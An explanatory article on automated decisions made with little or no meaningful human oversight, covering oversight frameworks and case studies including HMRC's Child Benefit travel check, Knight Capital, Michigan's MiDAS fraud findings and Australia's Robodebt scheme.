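# Automated decisions with no human in the loop, and what people can judge from the results alone

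## What it means for people to be out of the loop

In an automated decision, software decides something about a person or takes an action, using either fixed rules or a model trained on data. Governments use automated decisions to stop benefits, employers use them to screen applicants, and stockbrokers use them to send orders to exchanges. Often no person approves the individual decision, and the people responsible for the system see little of it beyond the results.

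In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began rolling out a new check on Child Benefit, a payment to people raising children. It compared its list of claimants with the Home Office's airline data to find anyone who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. HMRC suspended payments to thousands of the claimants it matched and sent them a long questionnaire asking them to prove that they were eligible. Polish Express' *Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, a Polish-language article based on the Guardian's reporting, describes a parent who missed a flight because their child had an epileptic seizure at check-in, but whose benefit was stopped anyway. Presumably the travel data showed a departure and no return.

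A 2024 pilot had included an early check of payroll records, which can show that a claimant is still working in Britain, but HMRC dropped that check for the rollout. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, and over 8,000 people who were entitled to the money lost it without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. Problems began to emerge in mid-October, and HMRC reported a rise in calls from claimants that month. HMRC restored the payroll check, reinstated some payments automatically and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

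HMRC also calculated that the rollout had saved £60 million. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reported that the auditors thought the department was right to look for new methods, and that they linked one of the errors to staffing problems.

Suppose an official had approved every one of those suspensions. If the screen had shown the travel match but no payroll record, the official would have had little reason to refuse most of them. A person added to a process also needs enough information to judge its decisions.

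### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's place in an automated system owe much to the debate about weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, described three classes of robotic weapon that it said people in the field already used. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

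The terms have nearly the same meanings for civilian systems. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or start each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or watches individual decisions, and people see them only afterwards, if at all.

Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. It cited a US Army lawyer who supports such weapons but accepted that the power to override one is meaningless if the operator just approves whatever it does. Human Rights Watch (2013) kept this position in a follow-up briefing that compared the three classes with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

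*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute, to test how much a supervisor must be able to do to count as in the loop. It models the system as a machine that pauses at certain points for a person to answer a question, then continues using the answer. A question is a "real query" only if the set of possible outputs depends on the answer, and the power to halt the machine does not count.

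Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three setups by how many real queries the machine makes to a person. If it makes none, the person does "trivial monitoring" and can only let the result through or stop it. If it makes exactly one, and the answer is the output, the person performs an "endpoint action". If it makes more than one, perhaps with no limit fixed beforehand, the setup is "involved interaction". A route planner, for example, can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work through the trip with the driver, from the departure time to the number of stops.

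A driver who can only accept or reject a single route is in the loop by the ordinary definition, because the car won't move without the driver's approval. But Chiodo and colleagues class this setup with human-on-the-loop supervision, since the driver adds nothing to the content of the decision. They still regard the power to stop as a crucial safety role, but that power does not provide a different answer to anyone who needed one.

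### Taking part and seeing how

Discussions of human oversight often confuse whether a person takes part before a decision takes effect with whether a person can inspect the decision, which means examining the inputs, the rule or model, and the weight each input had. When people cannot inspect a decision, they can judge it only by its result, which is output-only review. Taking part and being able to inspect can each be present or absent, so there are four possible combinations.

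| | People can see how the system reached the decision | People see only the result |
|---|---|---|
| **A person takes part first** | A driver settles departure time, stops and type of route step by step with a route planner | A border officer searches a traveller because software gave that traveller a high score |
| **No person takes part** | Software rejects every job applicant who lacks a qualification on the employer's published list | Software closes a social media account without explanation or appeal |

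People who take no part in an automated decision may still be able to check it. In the job applicant example, nobody approves each rejection, but anyone with the list and the application form can redo the decision in a minute and find a mistake.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, describes systems that combine airline booking records with other data, such as social media data bought from private companies, and give police a probability that a passenger belongs to some group of criminals. In theory, border officers are free to ignore the score. But the European border agency Frontex says officers take an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that an officer would ignore a lead from the system, partly because police forces use the results of searches, including those that find nothing, to calibrate it. His evidence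 about calibration is thin, since it rests on conversations with people who know the practice.

Whether someone can work out the reason for a decision also depends on who they are. HMRC's staff could work out why a payment had stopped, because it followed a simple rule about weeks abroad, but a parent whose payment stopped without warning was much less able to.

The two questions are also not wholly independent. Chiodo and colleagues argue that each real query exposes something of what the machine is doing at that moment, which turns one large black box into a chain of smaller ones. In practice, a person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions, but nobody could choose from a list of the million or so possible combinations of answers. But the setups that are easier to explain also make it harder to say whether the person or the machine was responsible for the outcome.

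### Why people cannot inspect a decision

Sometimes the operator knows how the system works and keeps it secret. According to Wagner (2019), when Facebook handled complaints it considered how many users had complained, what they complained about, how urgent the company thought the matter was, whether the media were covering it, and whether the complaint came from a privileged source such as a judge. Users who complained could not tell whether Facebook would respond or whether a person would ever look at the case. Requiring operators to disclose how their systems work could remove this kind of opacity.

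Disclosure is less informative when a system uses a learned model. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of automation: programmers may translate written rules into code, a model may learn to copy people's past judgements, or a model may learn to predict an outcome and the institution then acts on the prediction. If there are written rules, an inspector can compare the code with them. Nobody writes the rule that a model learns from data, and the weight of each input depends on what made the predictions accurate.

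Software that grades essays is one example. A model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may reproduce teachers' grades quite well, because better writers tend to use such words. But checking vocabulary does not test whether an essay is logical or its facts are correct. Someone who saw only the grades would find that they closely matched the teachers' and might reasonably conclude that the software was assessing the same thing.

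An automated system can act too fast for people to find a fault in time, even when the code is their own firm's. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the automated order router of Knight Capital, a US broker, turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Senior staff saw a large position building from the opening of the market but could not quickly tell where it came from. While trying to fix the fault, they removed new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused the same fault there.

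A high volume of decisions has a similar effect at a slower pace. Wagner cites content moderators in the Philippines who handle thousands of posts a day and have a few seconds for each.

Sometimes the records people need are missing or go unread. The SEC (2013) found that Knight's written description of its risk controls was incomplete and in places wrong, so the firm's reviewers had to find the missing parts before they could assess any control. Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but the firm had not designed those messages as alerts and staff generally did not look at them. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

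Software can also lose information at the start, by having no field for it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system that decided who should receive a state-provided caregiver. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. A reviewer who later checked the decision against the record would have found no error.

### Apparent and actual involvement

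Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for a system that is automated in every respect except that a person rubber-stamps the output. The person's check is a nominal review because it lacks the information, time or authority needed to change the result. Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. It is more likely when the operator has little time for the task, few qualifications and little support, and when the operator has to adapt to the system instead of the reverse. It is also more likely when the operator lacks relevant information, or lacks the authority to change a decision or shows no sign of using it. The last criterion is the operator's legal liability if the system fails. Greater liability makes quasi-automation more likely, because the organisation may want the operator there to take the blame.

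The law typically requires a human driver in the seat of a partly self-driving car, ready to take over. In the research that Wagner cites, drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to control the car adequately. Few emergencies allow that long, so the driver's presence may do more to settle who is liable than to prevent the accident.

The criteria are more useful as a list of questions than as a test, because they don't include thresholds, such as how many seconds of review are enough. The criterion about authority has another problem. Wagner treats an operator who hardly ever disagrees with the machine as very probably lacking agency, but a reviewer of an accurate system would also hardly ever disagree with it. To tell the two apart, one has to know not only the rate of disagreement but also whether the reviewer could have found an error if there had been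 one.

Wagner's larger worry is that legal safeguards that apply only to fully automated decisions, such as those in European data protection law, give organisations a motive to add a person who has no effect on the decision.

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, look at the matter from the other side of the counter. They ask whether a human seems to be involved, whatever the truth may be. For them a human is in the loop only if he or she has some meaningful influence over particular cases, which leaves out the engineers who designed the system. Where people appear to be involved and are, as in a traditional court hearing, they speak of "manifest humanity". A process that is automated and looks it is "full automation". The other two combinations mislead. "Faux automation" hides human work behind a machine: food delivery robots on the Berkeley campus looked self-directed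 while workers in Colombia sent them directions every five to ten seconds. "Skeuomorphic humanity" puts a human appearance on a process that a machine or a rulebook controls. (A skeuomorph is a design feature kept for show, like the shutter click of a phone camera.)

An automated decision can appear to involve human judgment because a real person delivers it. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a vehicle licensing office who tells a driver that an insurance card must be on paper, with no exceptions. The driver sees a person and supposes that a good argument might help, but the clerk has no power to change anything. People in the driver's place overestimate their chances to intervene and may direct their effort at someone who cannot act on it. Citizens also can hardly debate whether to automate some kind of decision if they do not know that it has already been automated.

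They do not condemn every such arrangement. Many people would want a person to tell them a grave prognosis, even if a machine had worked it out. That is a reason to have a person deliver the news, but delivering it does not involve checking the decision.

### Objectives and proxies

A system can work exactly as its designers specified and still produce results they did not want. They build it to satisfy an objective, which is a quantity or rule. What they care about is often hard to measure, so they choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it.

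Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a college that wants students who will do well academically. It trains a model on past students to predict each applicant's grade average, then admits the highest scorers. The grade average is only a proxy for scholarship, and students can raise it by taking easy courses, so the model would favour applicants likely to do that. The software would be working as specified, because its objective was to find the applicants with the best predicted grades. This is an example of literal optimisation, which means meeting the stated objective exactly while missing what the people who set it wanted. HMRC's travel match had a milder form of the same weakness, since a gap in the flight records is only a proxy for living abroad.

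A bad proxy can be hard to tell from an objectionable goal. One American healthcare system chose patients for a programme of extra care with software that used predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for healthcare needs. The software underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because less is spent on their care than on the care of equally sick patients of other races. The common reading is that the designers picked a poor proxy. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the healthcare system may in fact have wanted to cut costs, in which case the proxy was good and the goal was at fault. The list of chosen patients would be the same either way, so people can't tell from the results alone which explanation is right.

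### The case for automation

The clearest advantages of automated decisions are speed and lower cost. Even in its order against Knight, the SEC accepted that automated trading gives investors faster execution and some lower costs. Comparing a whole country's Child Benefit claims with its flight records by hand would be impractical. HMRC expects the automated match to save £366 million over the five years to 2029-30, according to the National Audit Office.

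Consistency matters to the people whom decisions affect. One official may decide differently on different days, and two careful officials may each be consistent and still disagree, so identical applicants can get different answers. Software applies the same rule every time. This makes decisions fairer, but only partly, because a consistent rule can still be arbitrary. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. And because software is consistent, a mistake in its rule affects everyone the rule covers.

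Automation can force institutions to state their goals. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research on American housing authorities that gave veterans priority over households especially burdened by rent, although helping those households seems closer to the basic purpose of housing assistance. The authorities rarely explained why. To use a predictive model, they would have had to name its target, which others could then have disputed.

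Institutions seldom leave decisions about jobs, credit or college places to one person's unaided judgement. Because individual judgement is opaque and prone to error, they make officials follow procedures, such as giving reasons and letting applicants correct their files. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use this point to answer the objection that human decision-makers are black boxes too, since officials cannot always explain their reasoning, make mistakes, and are often demonstrably more biased than models. They grant much of this but think the fair comparison is between the two systems as a whole, including the procedures around each. An automated system that drops the reasons and the appeal has removed the protections that made human opacity tolerable.

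Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept full automation where the stakes are low and the task is rote and uncontroversial. They also accept it in some cases where the stakes are very high, such as a lottery for a scarce good, because people don't want anyone's opinion about who deserves the good to affect the draw.

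## Michigan's automatic findings of unemployment fraud

When HMRC's flight match went wrong, parents lost their payments until they could show they were eligible. Michigan recorded people as fraudsters when they did not answer an automatic questionnaire about their unemployment benefits, and charged them a large penalty on top of the money they had to repay.

The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, the agency let the software decide many fraud cases with no staff involved. MiDAS used "logic trees", if-then rules that the agency supplied, rather than a learned model. FAST Enterprises, a software company, built the system, and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, advised the agency on fraud and managed the project.

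Fraud here means that a claimant misled the agency on purpose. People who misreport their wages by mistake may have to repay benefits, but they do not owe the penalty for fraud. Wage records can show that the agency paid someone too much, but not whether that person meant to mislead it.

### From a mismatch to a garnished wage

*Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes the process in detail. MiDAS compared the wages employers had paid with what claimants had reported, and flagged a claim when the two disagreed. The agency sometimes spread earnings evenly across weeks, which may have caused some of the mismatches. A notice to one claimant, Khadija Cole, listed her wages as $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014.

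MiDAS then issued a questionnaire. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded a finding that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency, although nothing in the program could establish intent. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.

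So the agency inferred intent from silence, which was unreliable partly because the questionnaires often went to people who had long since stopped claiming. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. In May 2014, after her former employer said she had quit, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not respond, and a year later MiDAS generated notices charging her $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had neglected the agency's letters because she was no longer seeking benefits. According to Government Technology, some automatic findings concerned cases from as far back as 2007.

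Even a claimant who opened the questionnaire might not have understood that they risked a fraud finding. A later ruling in the same case, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, March 2021), quotes the form, which mentioned only a "question of eligibility and/or qualification". The form listed the penalties for intentional false statements, but it did not explain why the agency was suspicious or warn that failing to respond would count as fraud. The agency's older form had been clearer. One version stated that the employer had supplied enough evidence to prove an overpayment, and printed the word "fraud" in capitals.

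After a default finding, MiDAS sent three documents together. The first explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The second had the same title and form number but announced the finding of fraud, with no supporting facts. The third listed the sums due, including a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500.

The claimant then had 30 days to appeal. If the claimant did not appeal, MiDAS sent a demand for the benefits, the penalty and interest. If the claimant did not pay, it arranged for the state and federal tax authorities to divert the claimant's tax refunds. The agency could also garnish wages, taking part of the claimant's pay through the employer. Between May 2014 and July 2016, it collected $5,983.71 from one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, by diverting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

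### How many findings were wrong

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the earlier ones. Working with the U.S. Department of Labor, it first reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from this review and concerns findings that MiDAS made without human backup.

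The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed so far that year. That August, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the complete figures, which cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

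| Review | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Complete review | Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Complete review | Software opened the case, then referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In all, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of those it reviewed. The 93% probably overstates the error rate for the automated group as a whole. If the 40,195 automated findings include all 22,427 cases from the first review, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest. This is a rough estimate because the agency's counts are not entirely consistent.

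In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, wrongly attributed the 93% figure to the state's Auditor General. The claimants' lawyers later conceded that the state had never produced an Auditor General's report with that figure and that they had taken the number from news articles.

Claimants could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks of the claim. The percentages therefore measure how often the agency was wrong about fraud, not how often it was wrong about an overpayment. They also don't show how much fraud it missed, because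 the reviewers looked only at people the agency had already accused.

### The difference that investigators made

The gap between 85% and 44% may reflect differences between the cases as well as the benefit of having a person involved, because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. If investigators tended to receive cases with stronger evidence, their findings would have survived more often even if they had added nothing. If they received the harder cases, the gap would understate their contribution. To measure that contribution, the agency would have had to take similar cases and randomly choose which ones went to an investigator.

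It's also unclear how much human judgement the second group involved. MiDAS recorded who had moved a case from one stage to the next, using "batch" for the software. In Mendyk's case, a staff member opened three fraud issues and the software decided them, with stage changes a few seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., but the agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the findings. If a witness who had reviewed the file could take the software's decisions for an examiner's, some cases may be in the wrong group.

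The 44% error rate is itself very high, and the district court described one likely cause. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they applied the same logic trees as the software. If an examiner has to find fraud whenever a form is not returned, the review is nominal, because the examiner will make the same mistake as the software.

The agency had previously relied more on staff discretion. CSG noticed that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive for the claimant, and advised the agency to reverse that culture. Some of that reluctance may have been good judgement about whether claimants intended to deceive.

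### What claimants, staff and judges could see

Many claimants first learned of the fraud finding when the state tried to collect money from them. Theresa Martin, who had collected benefits in 2013 while underemployed, told Northern Express that she "pretty much got a bill in the mail" for almost $9,000. The state later exonerated her. Michelle Davison said she found out when the IRS diverted her tax refund. One of her notices had come back to the agency as undeliverable. She then updated her address, but the agency never resent the questionnaire.

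Cahoo, however, testified that she had probably seen the documents, though she did not know whether she had read them. Someone logged in to her account 22 times between the questionnaire and the findings. Even a claimant who read every word of the documents would have found no reason in them for the accusation of fraud.

Staff could see more, but each team saw only its own part. Examiners could look up the history of a case, including the "batch" entries. The collections team worked from findings that were already final. Its head, Debra Singleton, testified that she had no role in judging whether a finding was right and no power to stop collection. Her staff told callers who asked about the finding itself to hang up and call customer service. If a claimant went bankrupt, another unit assembled the file for the state's lawyers without reviewing the documents in it.

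An administrative law judge could hear the claimant and look at evidence the agency never had. But judges saw only the cases that people appealed, which were 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, or about 7%. They did not see the thousands of similar findings that became final without an appeal. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them, but people who appeal are not a typical sample, so this figure does not measure the error rate.

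This helps explain why the errors took so long to surface. Most people who could have exposed a wrong finding learned of it only after the appeal deadline had passed, and the software treated their silence as confirmation. The totals did not settle whether the findings were correct, because a system that was good at catching fraud would also produce many fraud findings. MIRS News Service reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. After automatic findings had ended, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) counted fraud penalties of only $36,756 for 2018 and $372,250 for 2019 in its regular state cases. A fund balance is not the same as a year's penalties, but the difference is still large.

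Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had repeatedly recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, received updates on MiDAS at least every two weeks. She testified that there had been occasional small problems, "but it did what we thought it was to do." That may well be accurate, and it would make MiDAS a case of literal optimisation, because it faithfully applied agency rules that did not identify fraud. Moffett-Massey turned off the automatic findings after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud in matters such as late filing, which don't normally involve it.

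### The agency's and the vendors' defences

The agency's leaders argued that deciding such cases automatically was unprecedented and that they had no reason to think it was prohibited. In September 2015 a Labor Department official wrote to Moffett-Massey that an automated system was not allowed to determine fraud. She replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" reviewing the manuals without finding any such limit. The department formally found a violation that November. Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and the district court did not accept that software could be such a representative.

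The agency's officials also pointed out that claimants had agreed to check their accounts or keep their addresses current, and that they could appeal. Two of the five in the lawsuit, Mendyk and Cole, had signed agreements admitting fraud. In return, the agency accepted $6,793.70 from Mendyk for a debt of $23,304.70, and $7,523.83 from Cole for a debt of $21,569.83. A bankrupt person has good reason to sign for a discount of about two-thirds, whether or not she intended fraud, so the admissions are weak evidence. Mendyk maintained in the lawsuit that she had reported a wrong amount by mistake.

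FAST argued that it had only followed instructions, because the agency alone controlled the logic trees. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST employees had helped write the forms. The court found FAST's argument on causation stronger than the other vendor's, but left the question for trial because FAST had built the system and agreed to make its letters comply with the law.

CSG had sensibly proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions, for an examiner to review, and that the questionnaire explain the accusation. The agency adopted neither proposal. But under the first, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, which would have made agreeing easier. The state also relied on CSG to develop its request for bids, which called for a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention".

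Both firms called automatic adjudication a "myth". They said that MiDAS used no artificial intelligence and that human examiners had decided at least four of the five claimants' cases. The court replied that it did not matter whether MiDAS used artificial intelligence. Staff and software had both found fraud because the claimants had not answered, and the logic trees allowed no other result.

### The lawsuits and what people recovered

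The state settled an earlier federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection of the automated debts and review the findings. Cahoo and the others sued for damages and hoped to represent everyone in their position. They argued that the state had denied them due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property.

In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim go ahead but rejected the claims based on equal protection and unreasonable seizure. The judges wrote that "MiDAS did not create itself," rejecting the officials' argument that the system, not they, had caused the harm.

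In December 2020 the district court refused to let the five represent a wider class. Three months later it dismissed the claim of one of them, Hyon Pak, who had answered the older, clearer questionnaires, but held that Geskey and Moffett-Massey still had to face trial over the forms.

In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit reversed that last decision. Officials have qualified immunity from damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The evidence now showed that none of the four remaining claimants had lost benefits they were still receiving. The state took their money months or years after the findings, when they had already had a chance to appeal. The majority knew of no precedent that clearly forbade this, and said it would have decided the same way if staff had done everything by hand. Judge Batchelder dissented, arguing that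 the injury occurred when the agency made the finding, so a later chance to appeal was irrelevant.

The majority criticized MiDAS, writing that it makes no sense to let a computer program make fraud findings that depend on a person's intent. But its ruling left the claimants only the contractors to sue. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported that the claimants dropped their claims against the contractors too in January 2024. No trial decided whether FAST or CSG was liable.

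Claimants did better in the state courts. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in 2015, was a claim against the agency itself under Michigan's constitution, so officials' personal immunity was not an obstacle. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that the state disclosed at a hearing that it had also used MiDAS to search for fraud in claims from the six years before the system launched. The claimants' lawyer feared that some of those earlier claimants would have no remedy. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the claim for damages to proceed, and the state settled that autumn for a reported $20 million.

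Separately, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies, and the agency said it would hold off collection while an appeal was pending. The agency sometimes kept deducting money from people's benefits after correcting a finding. In 2021, Bridge Michigan reported that it was still taking nearly $300 every two weeks from a claimant named Christian for a debt of almost $2,600, although she said it had cleared her of fraud.

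## Income estimated by formula in Australia and South Africa

Income averaging means spreading a person's wages evenly over a period, as Michigan's agency sometimes did with the earnings that MiDAS checked. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used it to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments. South Africa's government uses software that estimates an applicant's income by adding up the money that reaches their bank account in a month, and the applicant gets no grant if the total is too high. Neither method uses a learned model, and anyone who can add and divide could check the result.

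### How Robodebt calculated a debt

"Robodebt" is the popular name for Australia's Income Compliance Program. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays the country's benefits. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the later public inquiry, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the program to recover overpayments from as far back as the 2010-11 financial year.

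People on these benefits had to declare their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held only what employers reported, usually one total per job for the year. The department's software compared the two sets of figures to find people who seemed to have earned more than they had declared.

barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog that reproduces the inquiry's description of the process, sets out what happened next. The system averaged the employer's figure if the recipient did not respond or gave no details that explained the difference. It also did so if the recipient agreed with the figure. Averaging meant dividing the amount equally among the fortnights in the period under review, which was often whatever period of employment the employer had indicated. For a full year, the system divided by 26.

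Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, for illustration, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
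| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit per fortnight | Not on benefit | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit after averaging | Not on benefit | A$450 |

The formula produces an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,850 in all. The true debt is zero, because the person correctly declared no earnings in those fortnights. Confirming the employer's total would not have helped, because the total was correct and the mistake was about when the person had earned it.

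Averaging is accurate for someone who earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period. It would also have worked in the example if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because the system would then have spread A$26,000 over 13 fortnights instead of 26. But exact dates don't help a casual worker whose hours change from week to week. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that stable earnings are unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours. They are particularly unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

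The error can also favour the recipient. Under the same illustrative rule, someone on benefit all year who earns A$200 in every second fortnight, and declares none of it, receives A$50 too much in each of 13 fortnights. The formula averages the earnings to A$100 a fortnight and so shows no debt, although the person owes A$650. Annual income can help identify cases worth checking, but it is not enough to calculate a debt.

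### The missing officer and the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer examined each mismatch and could ask the employer for payroll records before the department claimed any money. The department handled about 20,000 cases a year this way. The online system removed the officer from most cases and required the recipient to explain the difference online. At its peak, it opened about 20,000 cases a week.

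Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but recipients now had to disprove it, sometimes by finding payslips that were five or six years old. The department could demand the same records from employers, who were more likely to have kept them, but it no longer did so routinely. If a recipient could not find the payslips or never saw the letter, the department based the debt on its estimate.

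The calculation was easy to inspect. If the department had sent the person in the example a list of the fortnightly figures it used, they would have seen A$1,000 beside a fortnight without work and known that something was wrong. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found in 2017 that the letters and the online system did not explain averaging clearly. The first letters also left out the scheme's helpline number. Recipients could see that the department thought they owed money, but they could dispute it only by rebuilding their own pay history.

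Specialists were also slow to learn what the rule was. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford said he warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

### The government's defence and the Amato case

Ministers and officials said that the first letter was a request to explain a difference, not a demand for money. Recipients had always been required to report their earnings accurately, and the government had a duty to recover public money from those who had not. Officials added that the department had used averaging for many years.

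The first part of this defence is reasonable, since a mismatch with tax records is a good reason to ask someone about it. But it does not explain why the department treated a missing or incomplete answer as proof of a debt. The defence also appeals to past practice, but staff had mostly used averaging as a last resort after other enquiries, and a long-standing practice can still be unlawful.

A court considered the method only after the scheme had run for four years. Deanna Amato, a local government worker in Melbourne, learned that the department had put her tax refund of about A$1,700 towards an alleged debt of A$2,754 from a student payment in 2012. Victoria Legal Aid took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. Later that month it conceded the case, and the court declared by consent that the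 debt was invalid because averaged income alone could not show that she owed anything.

By then, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had collected about A$750 million of that, which it agreed to refund. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in a class action settlement, which a judge approved in 2021. The claimants later went back to court with evidence from the public inquiry, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

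### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, was the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia. It reported in July 2023 that income averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating benefits.

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts based on averaging would not comply with the legislation. The proposal that ministers approved the next year omitted this advice. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department similar advice in draft, and the department never asked for a final version.

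A tribunal that heard welfare appeals had also rejected the method. From March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered his reasoning. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so recipients with the same problem had no way to find out that someone else had already won. Each ruling corrected only one person's debt, and the software went on producing others the same way.

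Recipients did not know the rule, but that does not explain why the scheme lasted so long. It was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, as APRA notes, and officials had the legal advice throughout. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes wrote that she had expected to uncover how such a "patently unreliable" method became government policy, and that the number of other failures startled her. The arithmetic error takes a minute to find, but to establish who had known about it and when, her commission heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government.

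### Australian law since Robodebt

One of the commission's 57 recommendations called for better legal and ethical governance of automated decisions. Three years later Australia still had no general law on them. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Public consultation had closed in January 2025, but by November 2026 the government had given no date for a draft, according to the Vietnamese news report *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức, 2026).

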